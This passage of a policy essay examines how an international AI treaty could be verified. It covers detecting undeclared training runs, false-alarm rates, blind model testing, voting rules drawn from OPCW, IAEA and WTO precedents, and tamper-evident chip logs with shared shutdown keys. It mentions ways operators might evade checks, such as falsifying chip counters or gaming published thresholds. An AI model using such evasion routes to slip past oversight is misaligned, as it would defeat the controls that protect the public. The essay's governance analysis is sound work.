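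Automatic triggers would have changed little in Syria or Sudan, because no network of sensors detects chlorine attacks. The Secretariat would have had to rely on hospital reports or videos, which people can fake. Large training runs are easier to notice, because they use a lot of electricity for a long time, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared data center.

Many alarms would still be false. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy when the operators cooperated. Suppose 1,000 data centers declare that they are not training AI, and 10 of them are lying. Software with that accuracy would flag nine or ten of the liars and about 50 honest centers, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

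False alarms would do little harm if the first step was only a question. But the secretariat would have to send the question after every alarm, so that governments could not lobby over which alarms to pursue. Cheaters can also learn from a published threshold how much they can get away with. The secretariat could make this riskier by choosing some sites for inspection at random, which also needs no accuser.

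### Blind tests, shared results and a right of reply

To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the secretariat could send the model to test teams in three rival countries without telling them who developed it. Each team would also receive a harmless model and one with a dangerous ability that the secretariat already knew about, as the OPCW sends a blank and a control along with its samples. A team that condemned the harmless model or cleared the dangerous one would show itself to be incompetent or dishonest. Hiding a model's developer would be harder than hiding the origin of a soil sample, since a model's style often reveals who developed it.

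Existing treaties have good rules on sharing results, such as the CTBTO's duty to give members its raw recordings. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every member receives the final report of a challenge inspection, along with comments from the accusing state and the inspected state. The report must also describe how much access the inspected state gave, so any obstruction goes on record.

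If the OPCW had sent its members the dissenting assessments on Douma, there would have been much less to leak. Governments could have asked their own engineers to compare Henderson's calculations with the mission's. This probably would not have changed the finding or satisfied Russia, but it would have taken away the critics' best argument, that the Secretariat hid something. Rules on sharing evidence would not have helped with the American photographs of Syria's reactor, because inspectors can share only the evidence they have.

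AI test results are more dangerous to share than earthquake recordings. If a model can design a pathogen, the record of the test may contain the design. Competitors could also learn a lot from a model's answers. The secretariat could send every member the scores and methods, and let reviewers from several rival countries read the rest on its premises. Countries without a reviewer would have to trust another country's.

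### Three votes under different rules

The same vote can pass or fail depending on how the organization counts abstentions. The most recent of the three results below comes from Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. One of the IAEA board's 35 members did not vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*.

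| Decision (for–against–abstained) | Share of yes and no votes | Share if abstentions count | Share of all members or seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2002: dismiss Bustani (48–7–43) | 87% | 49% | 33% |
| OPCW, 2018: allow attribution (82–24–26) | 77% | 62% | 42% |
| IAEA Board, September 2026: report Iran (23–3–8) | 88% | 68% | 66% |

All three proposals won more than two thirds of the yes and no votes. If the two-thirds rule had also counted abstentions, Bustani would have kept his job, but the OPCW would not have gained the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. The report on Iran would still have passed, though it would have failed by one vote if it had needed two thirds of all 35 seats. A stricter rule that protects the head of a verification body from removal also makes it harder to act against violators.

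These figures hold only if governments would have voted the same way under every rule. That is doubtful, since Washington would have pressed the 43 abstainers much harder in 2002 if abstentions had counted against it.

Requiring a proposal to win more than half the votes of everyone taking part, including abstainers, would have saved Bustani and still let the other two decisions through. The motion against him would have fallen two votes short. But the same rule would have defeated the IAEA Board's accurate finding against Syria in 2011. The OPCW's Executive Council came close to a similar failure in July 2020. Arms Control Law reports that the Council endorsed the first formal finding against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, when it needed 28 votes in favor.

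Different decisions need different voting thresholds. Dismissing the head should require a large majority of all members, after a hearing. A finding by the secretariat could stand without majority approval.

### Findings that stand unless members reject them

The secretariat's finding could take effect unless two thirds of a 35-member board rejected it. The accused state's allies would then need 24 votes to block a finding. They had 3 votes on Iran in September 2026, or 11 counting every abstention, and 6 on Syria in 2011, or 17 counting every abstention. Governments would still decide how to respond to the finding. In 2003, when Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, this rule would have let the finding stand while the Board postponed any penalty.

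The WTO uses an extreme version of this rule. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a case could block the ruling (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). WTO members adopt every ruling unless there is a consensus against it, which would normally have to include the winner. By July 2023 they had adopted 202 panel reports and 124 appeal reports (*From Confrontation To Coexistence*). The United States could not block rulings it disliked, but it did block the appointment of judges.

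The European Union's experience with budget deficits is less encouraging. In 2003 finance ministers voted down a proposal by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that would have brought France and Germany closer to fines. After a reform in 2011, the Commission's recommendations on fines stood unless a large majority of governments rejected them. *Avoiding the Inappropriate* (Sacher 2021) found that the EU had still not fined any country for breaking the deficit rules. In 2016 the Commission proposed cancelling the fines against Spain and Portugal, which had missed their targets.

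In *The second death of the Stability Pact*, Gros (2016) cites reports that Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, personally lobbied several commissioners against the fines. Gros believes the lobbying decided the outcome. Sacher, who interviewed 22 officials from the Commission and national governments, argues instead that the Commission thought fines inappropriate and used the flexibility in the rules to avoid them. Both explanations imply that reversing the vote is not enough if the people who make the findings are reluctant to accuse anyone.

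Members would also find it harder to correct the secretariat's mistakes. In 2003 UNMOVIC wrongly presumed that Iraq still had anthrax, and Iraq could never have persuaded two thirds of the Security Council to reject that presumption. An AI treaty with reversed votes would need the protections for the secretariat's head even more. It should also let an accused state appeal to outside experts.

### If powerful states refuse to join

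A government that cannot steer a verification body may prefer to stay out of it. By the 2025 figures Gomes cites, an AI body without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. If violations were proportional to computing capacity, even perfect inspectors would catch only about a tenth of them. Inspectors who covered every country but missed four in five violations because of political pressure would catch about twice as many. But they would probably miss the violations that matter most, those in the countries with the most advanced models, and their reports could give false reassurance about those countries.

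The United States has not joined the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Forethought attributes this to the Authority's refusal to adopt weighted voting, in a note its author calls rough and based largely on conversations with language models, but the history is more complicated. In 1982 the Reagan administration rejected the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because it thought the United States would have too little say over seabed mining. In 1994 other states rewrote the mining rules to meet American objections. They reserved a seat for the United States on the Authority's Council and divided the Council into chambers. Three of the four members in the chamber for large consumers of minerals can now block a decision that everyone else supports.

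President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. The other states had given large consumers more power to block decisions, but the United States still did not join. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this by having any such privilege take effect only after the state that asked for it ratifies the treaty.

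The United States also has more to gain from an AI treaty than from the Authority. It can mine the seabed without the Authority's help, but it cannot inspect Chinese data centers without China's consent. China likewise needs American consent to inspect American data centers, and each needs evidence that the other will believe. Both therefore have a reason to accept inspectors with some independence, but only if they want limits on AI.

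Weighted votes are one possible compromise. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave the United States more than half the votes. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted the good publicity of an international organization. If members could not agree unanimously on a major decision, the United States needed support from others with 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. After 60 days, 8.5 percent was enough for some decisions, and the United States could get that without Europe.

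Weighted voting could work for an AI body's budget and technical standards, but not for its findings, because the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Even if it applied only to limits, a powerful state could choose a measure that favored its own companies, as the dispute over perplexity suggests.

Mutual inspection would be easier for the two rivals to accept, because each would send its own people. They could also copy earlier treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses against interfering with another state's satellites and sensors, and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. But everyone else would have to trust two governments that might agree to overlook each other's violations. The two could reduce this problem by sending copies of their measurements to a neutral secretariat, which could publish its own conclusions but not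 stop their inspections.

A small group of founders could agree faster than 190 states. American allies could probably adopt most of the rules proposed here, but that group would leave out China. If China were a founder, it and the United States would probably both want a veto. Forethought cites research showing that small organizations and security organizations are more likely to require unanimity. Founders also tend to keep their privileges. The IAEA's members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board, but the change is still not in force. Any founder's veto should therefore expire on a fixed date unless two thirds of the members vote to extend it.

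Mutual inspection with shared measurements seems the least harmful of these compromises. The United States and China would probably insist on inspecting each other anyway, and neither would gain a veto over the secretariat's conclusions.

### Who holds the keys to the chips

Some safeguards could be built into AI chips, so that inspectors would rely less on what companies and governments tell them. Ansari assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including meters inside the chips, are the least developed. He argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning it shows any tampering as an inspector's seal does, because making it completely tamper-proof is unrealistic.

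A chip could keep a tamper-evident log of how much computing it does. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry would make the later codes wrong. The chip would sign the log using a secret key stored in the chip, and inspectors would check the signature with the matching public key.

Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them, so an owner might be able to falsify them. A proposed design that is more secure would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. These would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, it would be widespread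 by 2032 at the earliest.

A manufacturer could keep a copy of a chip's secret key and use it to forge the log. China would have good reason to worry about this if American companies designed the chips. Each chip could instead generate its own key, so that nobody else ever had it. Inspectors from both countries could take apart a random sample of chips to check that they matched the agreed design.

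Some designs go further and stop a chip from working unless it receives a signed license. Whoever held the signing key could shut down a rival's data centers by refusing to renew their licenses. One design stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, which would make it hard to take this power away from a key holder whom members no longer trusted. Checking logs gives nobody the power to shut down chips, so a treaty should probably start with logs.

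If members wanted shutdowns as well, chips could run by default and stop only on a signed order. The members could split the signing key among five holders and require three of them to sign an order. Three dishonest holders could then shut down an innocent country's chips. Requiring four would make that harder, but any two holders could then block a justified shutdown, so a powerful state that held a share of the key might need only one ally to protect itself.
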